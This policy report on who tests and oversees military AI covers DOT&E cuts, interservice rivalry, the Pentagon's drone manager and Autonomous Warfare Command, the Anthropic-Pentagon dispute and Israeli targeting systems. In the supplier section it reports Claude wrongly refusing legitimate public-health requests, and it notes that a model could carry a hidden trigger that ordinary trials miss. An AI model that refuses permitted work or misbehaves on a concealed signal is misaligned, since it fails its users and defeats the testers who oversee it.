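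Testing can also speed up adoption. The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that trustworthy systems would overcome users' hesitancy. Delivering an autopilot early gains nothing if pilots don't trust it and switch it off, as happened in DARPA's flight tests.

### What can Congress do?

Congress can write a policy into law, and a board that may waive only non-statutory requirements can then no longer waive it. Congress also sets each office's budget, demands reports, orders GAO reviews and confirms DOT&E's director. It has used several of these powers since the cuts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its statutory work, including money for outside research centres. Appropriators separately ordered a report, within 60 days, on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

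The Pentagon had still not submitted that report in May 2026. The members who wrote to Hegseth that August said that the department was also not meeting the funding requirement, and that DOT&E's budget had been cut by almost 80%. Avant's theory of divided control would predict this kind of stalemate. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

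The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 gives Congress another chance. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate panel had by then approved its own provisions (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Congress had yet to merge the two versions in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. POGO (2026) describes the bill as "almost done", but no final text appears to have been published by early December.

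Ideas under discussion include a legal requirement to review autonomous weapons, criteria for testing AI, and a repository of AI incidents. Their value would depend heavily on their wording.

Putting the weapons review into law would prevent a secretary from abolishing it by memo and settle the doubt about whether the Barrier Removal Board can waive it. It would also make the review harder to correct. If Congress copied the directive's current definitions, software that ranks targets would remain outside the review until Congress passed another law. A shorter statute could require the review and a report on each waiver but leave the definitions to the department.

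Congress can't sensibly set an acceptable error rate for every system, but it could require an official to state one before testing begins. That would prevent the department from deciding that 2% is acceptable only after finding six failures in 300 trials. Without such a rule, a law requiring "rigorous" testing would add little to NSPM-11.

An incident repository could address a gap in NSPM-11 if Congress does not reuse the memorandum's definition of an incident, which covers "performance degradation" and the loss or leakage of data. A model that mislabels one civilian truck in 100, the same rate as in its tests, has not degraded, so a wrong strike based on its error might not qualify. A useful repository would record harmful errors whether or not anyone expected them, let units report directly so that superiors could not filter the reports, and have investigators to read them.

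DOT&E would struggle to supply those investigators or to enforce new test criteria. If the law added only one in ten of the Pentagon's 378 known AI projects to DOT&E's oversight list, the list would grow to about 211 programmes, or 4.7 for each of the office's 45 civilian posts. DOT&E would then need roughly 70 to 100 posts to return to its 2024 workload per post, depending on which count of its original staff is right.

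GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to put middle-tier programmes explicitly within DOT&E's remit, restore its senior deputies, and provide it with a government-run database of test results and more secure workspace. Congress could also set a minimum number of staff in law, which would be harder to evade than a duty to request "sufficient" money. The defence authorisation bill can create those posts, but a separate appropriations bill has to fund them.

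## Does rivalry between armed services improve testing or weaken it?

The American armed services compete for money, equipment and missions. Now that DOT&E has fewer people to look for faults, it matters more whether the services will point out faults in each other's systems. Some defence policy scholars think civilians should encourage this rivalry. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has done the opposite with drones, giving one manager control over much of the services' work and planning a single command.

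### What rivals reveal

Sapolsky argues in *Interservice Competition* (1997) that civilians get information, bargaining power and new ideas when the services compete. An official who wants to know whether aircraft carriers are easy to attack should ask the Army and Air Force as well as the Navy. Civilians also find it hard to overrule generals and admirals who all agree, but much easier if one service takes their side.

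Sapolsky's main example is Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile. The Navy developed it in the 1950s because it feared losing nuclear deterrence entirely to the Air Force. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, compared Polaris with Trident II, a later missile that the Navy developed while the services were cooperating. Both missiles offered a better alternative to land-based forces vulnerable to Soviet attack. Those forces became harder to destroy after the Navy treated Polaris as a competitor to them, but not after it treated Trident II as a complement. Cote concludes that relations between the services explain the difference better than conflict with civilians or bargaining inside the Navy.

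In the Trident II case, a known weakness persisted when no rival had a reason to keep raising it. But there are only two cases, and Cote describes the evidence from the second as somewhat weaker. People could also see without a test that a missile in a known place was vulnerable.

The Bradley dispute is closer to AI testing. James Burton, who challenged the army's choice of shots, came from a rival service, but a central office gave him access. CSIS's *Bad Idea* suggests that if a service still had an alternative to the F-35 fighter, its advocates might be publicising the F-35's flaws, but DOT&E publicised many of them anyway.

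Even a poorly informed rival could make a difference. In the earlier example based on Feaver's model, civilians had a 24% chance of discovering that a service had skipped its desert trials, and it took 25% to deter the service. If a rival has an independent 10% chance of finding out and telling them, the total rises to about 32%, and the service runs the trials:

1 − 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.316

However, services often prefer to keep quiet about each other. Sapolsky compares them to companies that collude, since each protects its favourite programmes by leaving the others' alone. CSIS blames stable budget shares, because with these a service gains more when the total budget grows than when a rival is embarrassed. If the services have such an understanding, the rival's 10% falls to zero.

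### A race to field first

Rivalry can also give a service a reason to skip tests that it would otherwise run. Suppose two services are developing drones for the same job, and the Pentagon will give one of them a budget worth 100. If both test properly, or both skip the tests, each has an even chance. If only one skips, it is ready sooner and wins 90% of the time. Let *L* be the expected loss to a service from skipping the tests. Its expected gain is then:

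| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Service tests** | 50 | 10 |
| **Service skips** | 90 − *L* | 50 − *L* |

A service does better by skipping the tests if *L* is below 40, whatever its rival does. If *L* is 20, both services skip and each expects 30, although each would have expected 50 if both had tested. A service with no rival would test, because it would receive the 100 either way and would lose 20 by skipping. The Pentagon can make testing the better choice for rivals too by refusing to consider any drone that has not passed, because a service that skips then wins nothing.

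Leaders do not always choose the better-supported option. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, writes that the Joint Chiefs wanted to send 90,000 more troops to Vietnam when Lyndon Johnson, for electoral reasons, wanted to send as few as possible. The Marine commandant broke with the Joint Chiefs and offered a plan for 5,000 Marines, which Johnson accepted. Rivalry gave Johnson an alternative, but it appealed to him mainly for political reasons. Similarly, a service that promises a drone by spring could win approval over one that asks for another season of trials.

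A service also has more reason to hide a failed trial if it expects rivals to use the failure against it. Wood notes that the chiefs have refused to share logs of their internal procurement deliberations with the defence secretary, to preserve their information advantage. Sagan warns that people conceal near misses to avoid blame, and whole services competing for budgets could do the same.

Separate testing can waste evidence too. If two services each run 150 trials of the same model without a failure, each can claim only that the failure rate is below about 2%. Combining the 300 trials would support a claim that the rate is below 1%, provided that both services tested the same version and counted the same errors as failures. If both tested only in clear air, even the combined trials would not show how often the model fails in dust.

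### When should rivalry help?

Wood, who favours more competition, thinks civilians struggle to judge the services partly because the services do different jobs. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt noticed how little staff work supported the American chiefs' plans only when he could compare those plans with British ones. Wood would therefore give the services more similar tasks.

AI models should be easier to compare than war plans, because testers can run two models on the same images. The services would first need a common definition of failure and access to each other's test data. Without that data, an army officer can work out that an aircraft carrier is a large target, but not that the navy's model fails in dust.

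Someone outside the services should judge the contest, hold the secret test images and retest the winner, which may have won by luck. Suppose four services submit models that all have a true error rate of 2%, and each model faces 100 trials. There is about a 43% chance that at least one of them makes no errors, and an official could then give the whole budget to a model that is no more accurate than the others.

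The stakes also need to be moderate. Sapolsky borrows Sanford Weiner's term "constrained autonomy" to describe organisations that are fairly secure but uncertain about their future. A service that might lose one contract can more easily admit a bad result and repair the fault, but it has a strong reason to conceal the result if it might lose its whole drone programme. CNAS's *Interservice rivalries* (2020) proposes that the secretary have the services compete to solve real operational problems and give them extra money to implement the best solutions. That could improve safety if test results help decide which solution is best.

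### Replicator, separate projects and Maven

American drone programmes have met only some of these conditions. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within 24 months to keep pace with China. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the initiative to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy.

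Under Replicator, the services proposed candidates and central officials outside the services chose among them. But the program's best-known goal was to deliver thousands of systems by a set date, which rewards early fielding. It reportedly delivered hundreds by then. Testers may have held back unreliable drones, or factories and budgets may just have been too small. The Pentagon has not published comparable test results for the candidates, so outsiders can't tell whether competition exposed any faults.

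In July 2025 Hegseth gave the services more freedom to run their own projects, ordering them to set up their own drone units and purchasing offices, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026* reports that colonels and Navy captains were to enable the buying and testing of small drones. That is a good way to try many designs quickly, but the officer who wants a drone may also end up judging its trials. GAO also found that the services were not sharing much about AI oversight.

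Project Maven has moved between central offices rather than between rival services. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, created it in April 2017 as a small team under the under secretary for intelligence. In 2023 most of it moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, while CDAO took other parts. When Maven became a formal programme in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered it moved to CDAO and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir, the main supplier.

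With every such transfer, the new office may not receive the old test records or learn of unresolved faults. Rivalry between services is unlikely to correct that, because several of them use Maven and none gains much in competing for funding by publicising Maven's errors.

### One manager for drones

On 29 June 2026, less than a year after telling the services to build their own drone offices, Hegseth put most of their work under one official. His order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), created a manager who reports directly to the deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg. The portfolio includes small and medium-sized drones, most uncrewed boats, ground vehicles, and the AI that controls them or coordinates swarms. Existing major programmes are exempt. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy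 work under new drone boss* reported that the Pentagon would not say at first whether anyone held the job.

The order gives the manager a part in four of the five powers over safety testing:

| Power | The manager's role |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Sets safety certification standards for the portfolio |
| Running the tests | Oversees operational tests, with the services' support |
| Seeing the results | Reports test outcomes to the deputy secretary every quarter and helps decide which information to classify |
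| Stopping or waiving | Decides when a system is ready for mass production, and can halt fielding as far as the law allows |
| Investigating failures | None specified |

The manager also directs budgets and decides whether programmes may pass from one stage to the next. The Bureau of Ordnance had similar powers over the Mark 14 torpedo. Unlike Newport's engineers, the new manager does not design the weapons, and so may find it easier to admit a fault. But the manager has a strong incentive to deliver. Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount", and he exempted the manager's posts from hiring freezes and staff cuts, 13 months after ordering the cuts at DOT&E.

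The services can still raise objections, because their civilian secretaries sit on an executive board that advises the manager. Hegseth did not name DOT&E to the board, though Feinberg can add it. The services must also coordinate with the manager before they discuss the testing of these systems with Congress. This requirement does not necessarily give the manager a veto, but it could discourage rival services from revealing faults. Sapolsky observes that disputes between services usually involve appeals to Congress, and Wood describes hearings as a chance for a service chief to disclose information that damages a rival.

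The order also leaves the senior review of autonomous weapons in place. The under secretary for acquisition must still sign off before a weapon is fielded. But Hegseth told the same official to support the manager, who takes precedence on drone purchases, so refusing to sign off may now be more awkward.

Supporters can reply that the old arrangement was too scattered to be safe. On 5 August the Navy created its own manager for robotic systems, who is to work with the Pentagon's manager. In the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), officials said years of fragmented requirements and purchasing had dispersed accountability and slowed delivery.

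There is a serious case for a single manager on grounds of safety as well as speed. If the army finds a fault in an autopilot that the navy also uses, a single manager can warn both and halt deliveries. A manager can also make two services count failures in the same way, so that each can use the results of all 300 trials instead of only its own 150, at no extra cost.

Shortening the chain of command may help too. Wood cites a calculation by the economist Gordon Tullock that if officials at each of ten levels carry out 90% of their orders, those at the bottom carry out about 35% of what the leader wanted. With five levels, the figure would be 59%. Centralisation can provide the common standard and shared data needed for rivalry to be useful, but a manager responsible for delivery is not an impartial judge.

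### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Such commands normally fight with forces the services have trained and equipped. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth also wants this one to have "service-like authorities" and said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". He argued that Ukraine's experience shows the value of a system built to adapt quickly.

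A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command. In a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser said they intend to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October.

Some rivalry will probably survive. Each service is to create a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army also has a new command with its own acquisition plans, according to Myers (2026) in *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*.

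But those components may not criticise one another as freely as the services can. Wood borrows Tullock's distinction between "barons", whose expertise and standing give them some independence, and "courtiers", who depend on their superior. A service chief has decades of expertise, a separate budget and a legal right to speak to Congress. An officer who relies on the new command for drones and money would be closer to a courtier. India, which also plans joint commands, will have to decide how much independence its services keep.

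### What needs an act of Congress?

The president could probably create the headquarters without a new law, although Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs statutory authorisation. The U.S. Code already lets the president establish such a command through the defence secretary, and Trump used that power in 2018 to order the creation of Space Command. The Senate would still have to confirm the headquarters' four-star commander.

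Congress would have to pass a law to give the new command lasting power to buy equipment, as it did for Special Operations Command, the closest precedent. Some senators already like the general idea of a new command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposed a four-star command for robot warfare, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

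West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". In the June order, Hegseth used existing law to let the drone manager approve programme milestones and direct the services' purchases, and he could presumably give a commander some of the same powers. A later secretary could withdraw them just as easily. Hegseth can't delegate powers he lacks, such as spending money that Congress has not provided or excusing a major programme from the operational tests required by law.

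Money may be the larger obstacle. The command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the bill's passage is in doubt. The Senate Appropriations Committee has warned that one-time funding will not be enough to make progress on drones. If money is short, the command may put off hiring testers, because it can open with just a commander and some drones.

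### Who would test what the command buys?

The services' own test agencies could test what the command buys. They have ranges and trained staff, and their officers would not owe their promotions to the new commander. A service that had lost a drone programme to the command might test the replacement especially hard, which is the kind of rivalry Sapolsky wants. Alternatively, the command could create its own test unit, the drone manager could supervise the trials, or DOT&E could add the command's purchases to its oversight list. The milestones Vincent reports do not include choosing among these options.

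An in-house tester would be fastest, since the people flying a drone could report a fault to its engineers the same day. But one headquarters would then write the requirement, buy the drone, test it and use it. If its planners overlooked the effect of dust, its testers might well overlook it too, and there would be no rival service with a competing drone and a reason to point out the omission.

Buying one drone model for every service also concentrates the risk. Suppose four services use different models, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. There is a 34% chance that at least one model is faulty, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four are. If the services share one model with the same 10% chance of a fault, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected. The four models would not be fully independent if they used the same supplier's autopilot, and thorough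 testing could make the shared model much safer than this example assumes. The case for a single model therefore depends on how well it is tested.

Congress could require independent testing in return for giving the new command powers like those of a service. A law could give the command the same testing and review duties that Special Operations Command has under Directive 3000.09. It could also require the command to use operational testers who do not report to its commander, and to send their results to DOT&E.

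## Can the company that supplies the AI set limits on its use?

Whoever tests AI for the Autonomous Warfare Command will often test a model that a company has already shaped. The supplier chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and runs the first safety evaluations. It may also forbid some uses in its contract. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, insisted on two such limits, and its resulting dispute with the Pentagon went to court.

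### What does a supplier control?

A supplier's power depends on where the model runs. In a hosted service, the customer sends requests to the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change the model, block requests or close the account. With a delivered model, the customer or a contractor runs a fixed copy on other computers.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave safely, monitoring software looks for harmful requests and sometimes intervenes, and customers accept a usage policy. Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Its monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy is purely a contract term, because Anthropic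 can't enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The company also can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. To make changes, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving it.

| Power | What the supplier controls | What the military customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Which requests it trains the model to refuse, and which uses it will agree to | How many errors are acceptable in a military task |
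| Running the tests | Evaluations during development | Tests of the delivered model with its own operators |
| Seeing the results | Training records and its own scores, unless the contract makes it share them | Requests, answers and test results on classified networks |
| Stopping or waiving | Refusing to sell, withholding new versions and, in a hosted service, cutting off access | Whether units get the model, and with which checks left out |
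| Investigating failures | Knowledge of how it trained the model | Logs of what the model and its users did |

Safety training can itself cause failures by making a model refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A model might similarly refuse a military planner who asks about nerve agents in order to protect troops.

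Testers can find many of these refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 200, a trial of 300 representative requests has about a 78% chance of producing at least one refusal. But a malicious supplier could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a rare signal, and ordinary trials would almost certainly miss that. So a military customer has to trust its supplier to some extent, however much it tests.

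### The dispute of early 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

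On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general policy. The AI strategy that created the Barrier Removal Board also requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

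Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and they would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do".

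The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the supply chain label that day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its products removed within 180 days. On the morning of 4 March, however, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

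Two days earlier, Michael had argued for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

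Michael added in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. If so, the arrangement would have been unworkable in combat, where there may be no time for a call. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. The older one defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company could get into deployed models, and had conceded that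 Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and did not order it to buy Claude.

The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority did not think the law required a bad motive. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch, but the judges pointed out that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson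 dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

The judges also disagreed about how far testing could settle the matter. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would miss hidden biases or drift. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than take the time to examine every possible use of Claude. That reasoning is persuasive for deliberate sabotage, which tests may well miss, but weaker for unwanted refusals, which testers can count.

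The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

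### Does a refusal stop anything?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. A company comes close to having a veto if the armed forces depend on its model and cannot replace it. The Pentagon was already reducing its dependence on Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and from May the Pentagon could choose from more suppliers on its classified networks.

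With several suppliers, one company's refusal is unlikely to prevent a use. Suppose five companies could each provide a suitable model, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing a use it considers unsafe. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The company that agrees may have a better model, or it may just be less careful. The Pentagon can't tell which from the company's willingness to sell, so it still has to test the model for that use. A competitor's opinion can't replace that test either. Amodei, for example, reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

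### What the White House requires of suppliers

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. They must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

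The first clause has military value because a commander who depends on a hosted model needs to know that the supplier can't switch it off during a battle because of a policy dispute, a billing error or pressure from another government. The clause also stops the supplier from replacing a tested model with an untested one.

But the supplier also loses the power to act quickly when it discovers a fault. Suppose a fielded model is making 100 mistakes a month instead of the expected 20. If officials take half a month to approve a repair, the delay leads to about 40 extra mistakes. Checking the repair first may still be right, because a rushed fix can introduce a worse fault. The clause is therefore safest when an official can approve an emergency shutdown within hours, but NSPM-11's public text names no such official.

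The termination clause could improve safety as well as weaken it. NSPM-11 also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, so an agency could use the clause against a supplier that keeps delivering faulty models. Crowell & Moring, however, reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal may not count as a pattern, but officials decide what does. If a company sees a one in ten chance of losing a $200 million contract by calling its model unfit for a task, its expected loss is $20 million. It might stay silent, or agree to the sale and leave the military to find the problem.

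This is the same problem as Sagan's unreported near misses. The government could reduce it by promising not to count an accurate warning about performance as part of a "pattern of conduct".

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had more control over a military customer than Anthropic did, because it hosted the service. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the report, including details about Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

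On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by an unnamed unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He explained that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service forbid. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

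This refusal was based on values, not reliability, since nobody had complained that the storage or the AI worked badly. It probably had a limited effect on the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the August story. Israeli intelligence also builds much of its own software, which a supplier's terms do not cover.

Microsoft learned about the alleged surveillance from journalists, which suggests that even a company hosting a military customer's data may know little about what the customer does. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from reading the files. Anthropic set its limits before any known breach, but it would have been even less likely to discover one on classified networks.

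### Who should decide?

Feaver and Kohn argue that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong". The same argument applies to suppliers, because voters cannot remove a chief executive any more than they can remove a general. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Letting every supplier write its own rules could also be impractical, because a headquarters using five models might have to follow five different definitions of surveillance in a single operation.

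Still, a model may perform a lawful task badly. For example, it may fail to mark military trucks correctly in drone video when there is dust. The "any lawful use" clause does not cancel the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons, but it leaves the Pentagon as the only judge of reliability. The Pentagon's leaders have already cut its independent testing office.

A supplier may know about weaknesses that a few hundred trials would miss, because it has seen the training data and many more failures. It may also decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left the government free to use someone else's model as it wished. But replacing a product that is already in many systems takes months, so a supplier that threatens to leave in the middle of a war has leverage. A contract could address this by requiring a long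 notice period, without forcing the company to accept new uses.

A company may refuse a use because of reliability or because of values, and one way to tell which is to ask what evidence would change its mind. Better test results should eventually resolve Anthropic's stated doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons. Its objection to mass surveillance is mostly about values, and a more capable model would make that objection stronger. The two reasons overlap in practice. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

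If a company says its AI is too unreliable for a military use, it should specify which task the AI fails at, how often and in what conditions, and government testers should try to reproduce the result. Officials have reason to be sceptical of what suppliers say about reliability, because a supplier may exaggerate a weakness to avoid work it dislikes or conceal one to win a contract.

When a supplier bases limits on its values, the question is political, and Congress is better placed than the supplier to settle it. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would require operators to be able to intervene in autonomous systems, but it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than several Democratic senators' proposals. Legislators may therefore reject the limits Anthropic wanted.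 If they do, the company could still decline to sell, but it would have a weaker claim to be defending democratic values against the government.

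## Who checks military AI in Israel?

The Pentagon could argue with Anthropic because it was buying an outside company's model, but Israel's best-known targeting tools came from inside its own armed forces. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to examine as possible targets, and Lavender deals with people. There is no supplier to object and no contract that could require test results, so any checks have to come from the army itself or from the civilian bodies above it.

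### An army with few civilian rivals

Under a basic law of 1976, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answer to the government, and the chief of staff is subordinate to the defence minister. But in practice soldiers and civilians are hard to tell apart, because the state conscripts most Jewish men and women, many stay in the reserves for years, and retired generals often go into politics. Yitzhak Rabin, Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon were all generals before they became prime minister.

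Ministers also depend on the army for much of what they know. Military Intelligence writes the main national intelligence assessment, and the General Staff has far more planners than the civilian National Security Council, which was created only in 1999. The Winograd Commission, an official inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war, criticised the government for going to war without a detailed plan or a serious look at the alternatives. Frequent wars have left ministers little time to build up their own staff.

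Scholars disagree about what this does to civilian control. In *Generals in the Cabinet Room* (2006), Yoram Peri treats politicians and officers as partners who bargain, and thinks the officers gained influence when politicians were divided and the military was fighting long campaigns against Palestinian armed groups. His account suggests that better staff could strengthen civilian control by helping civilians bargain harder.

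Oren Barak and Gabriel Sheffer doubt that the civilian and military sides are separate. In *Israel's Security Networks* (2013) they describe an informal network of serving and retired officers, politicians, officials and businesspeople who share a view of security and move between one another's institutions. If Barak and Sheffer are right, giving the Defence Ministry more testers would achieve less than Peri's account implies, because the testers might come from the units whose systems they were testing and hope to work with them again.

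Yagil Levy, a political sociologist, distinguishes control of the army from control of militarism. An army can obey every civilian order in a society that rarely questions whether to use force. In *Israel's Death Hierarchy* (2012), he argues that as Israelis became less willing to accept soldiers' deaths, the army shifted more of the risk onto enemy civilians. If so, pressure from voters would lead to careful testing of a vehicle that carries conscripts, but not of software that picks targets in Gaza. Feaver's model predicts much the same for a service that is left unmonitored.

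Eyal Zamir's career fits Barak and Sheffer's account. A retired general, he became director general of the Defence Ministry and initiated its AI and Autonomy Administration, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025). He is now chief of staff and is setting up the army's own branch for AI and unmanned systems, so the ministry's administration would have to question plans made by the man who initiated it.

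### Who holds the five powers?

Israel does not appear to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders have to piece the arrangement together from general laws, the army's statements and testimony. For targeting software it looks roughly like this:

| Power | Who mainly holds it | Who outside the army could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Military Intelligence, which writes the procedure for identifying targets, with advice from military lawyers | The cabinet and defence minister, and the Supreme Court on points of law |
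| Running the tests | Intelligence personnel, according to former users | The Defence Ministry's research directorate, mainly for systems it develops |
| Seeing the results | Intelligence commanders and the General Staff | The State Comptroller and the Knesset's defence committee, if they ask |
| Stopping or waiving | The chief of staff and commanders below him | The defence minister and the cabinet |
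| Investigating failures | The army, with the Military Advocate General deciding on criminal cases | The Attorney General and the Supreme Court |

The air force plans and flies the strikes, near the end of the process. It has its own AI system, Fire Factory, which analyses data to speed up the planning of airstrikes and was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021 (IEMed, 2025). The air force has a reason to want accurate targets, because even a well-planned strike hits the wrong house if the man has been wrongly identified. But there is no public sign that it tested the intelligence units' models for itself.

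The Defence Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration, part of the research directorate, is meant to lead research, development and "force build-up" across all the military branches, in partnership with the IDF. That gives it a stake in the adoption of AI, much as Emil Michael has at the Pentagon. It may also never handle software that an intelligence unit writes for itself.

The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee hears secret briefings, but the governing coalition normally has a majority on it. The State Comptroller can audit the army and demand documents, though parts of its reports may stay secret for security reasons. Either body could expose a skipped test but, unlike DOT&E, neither has to approve test plans in advance, so someone has to suspect a problem before either investigates.

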